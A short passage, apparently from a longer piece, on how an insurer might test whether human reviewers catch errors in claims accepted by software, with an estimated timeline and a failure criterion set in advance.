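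Even if reviewers can recognise only half of the errors, the first measurement would probably show an improvement after about five weeks, once the auditors had read roughly 2,400 accepted claims from each group.

The insurer should also decide in advance what would count as failure. If reviewers who have enough time and no fear of punishment still miss most of the errors, the insurer should fix the software or stop using it for these claims.
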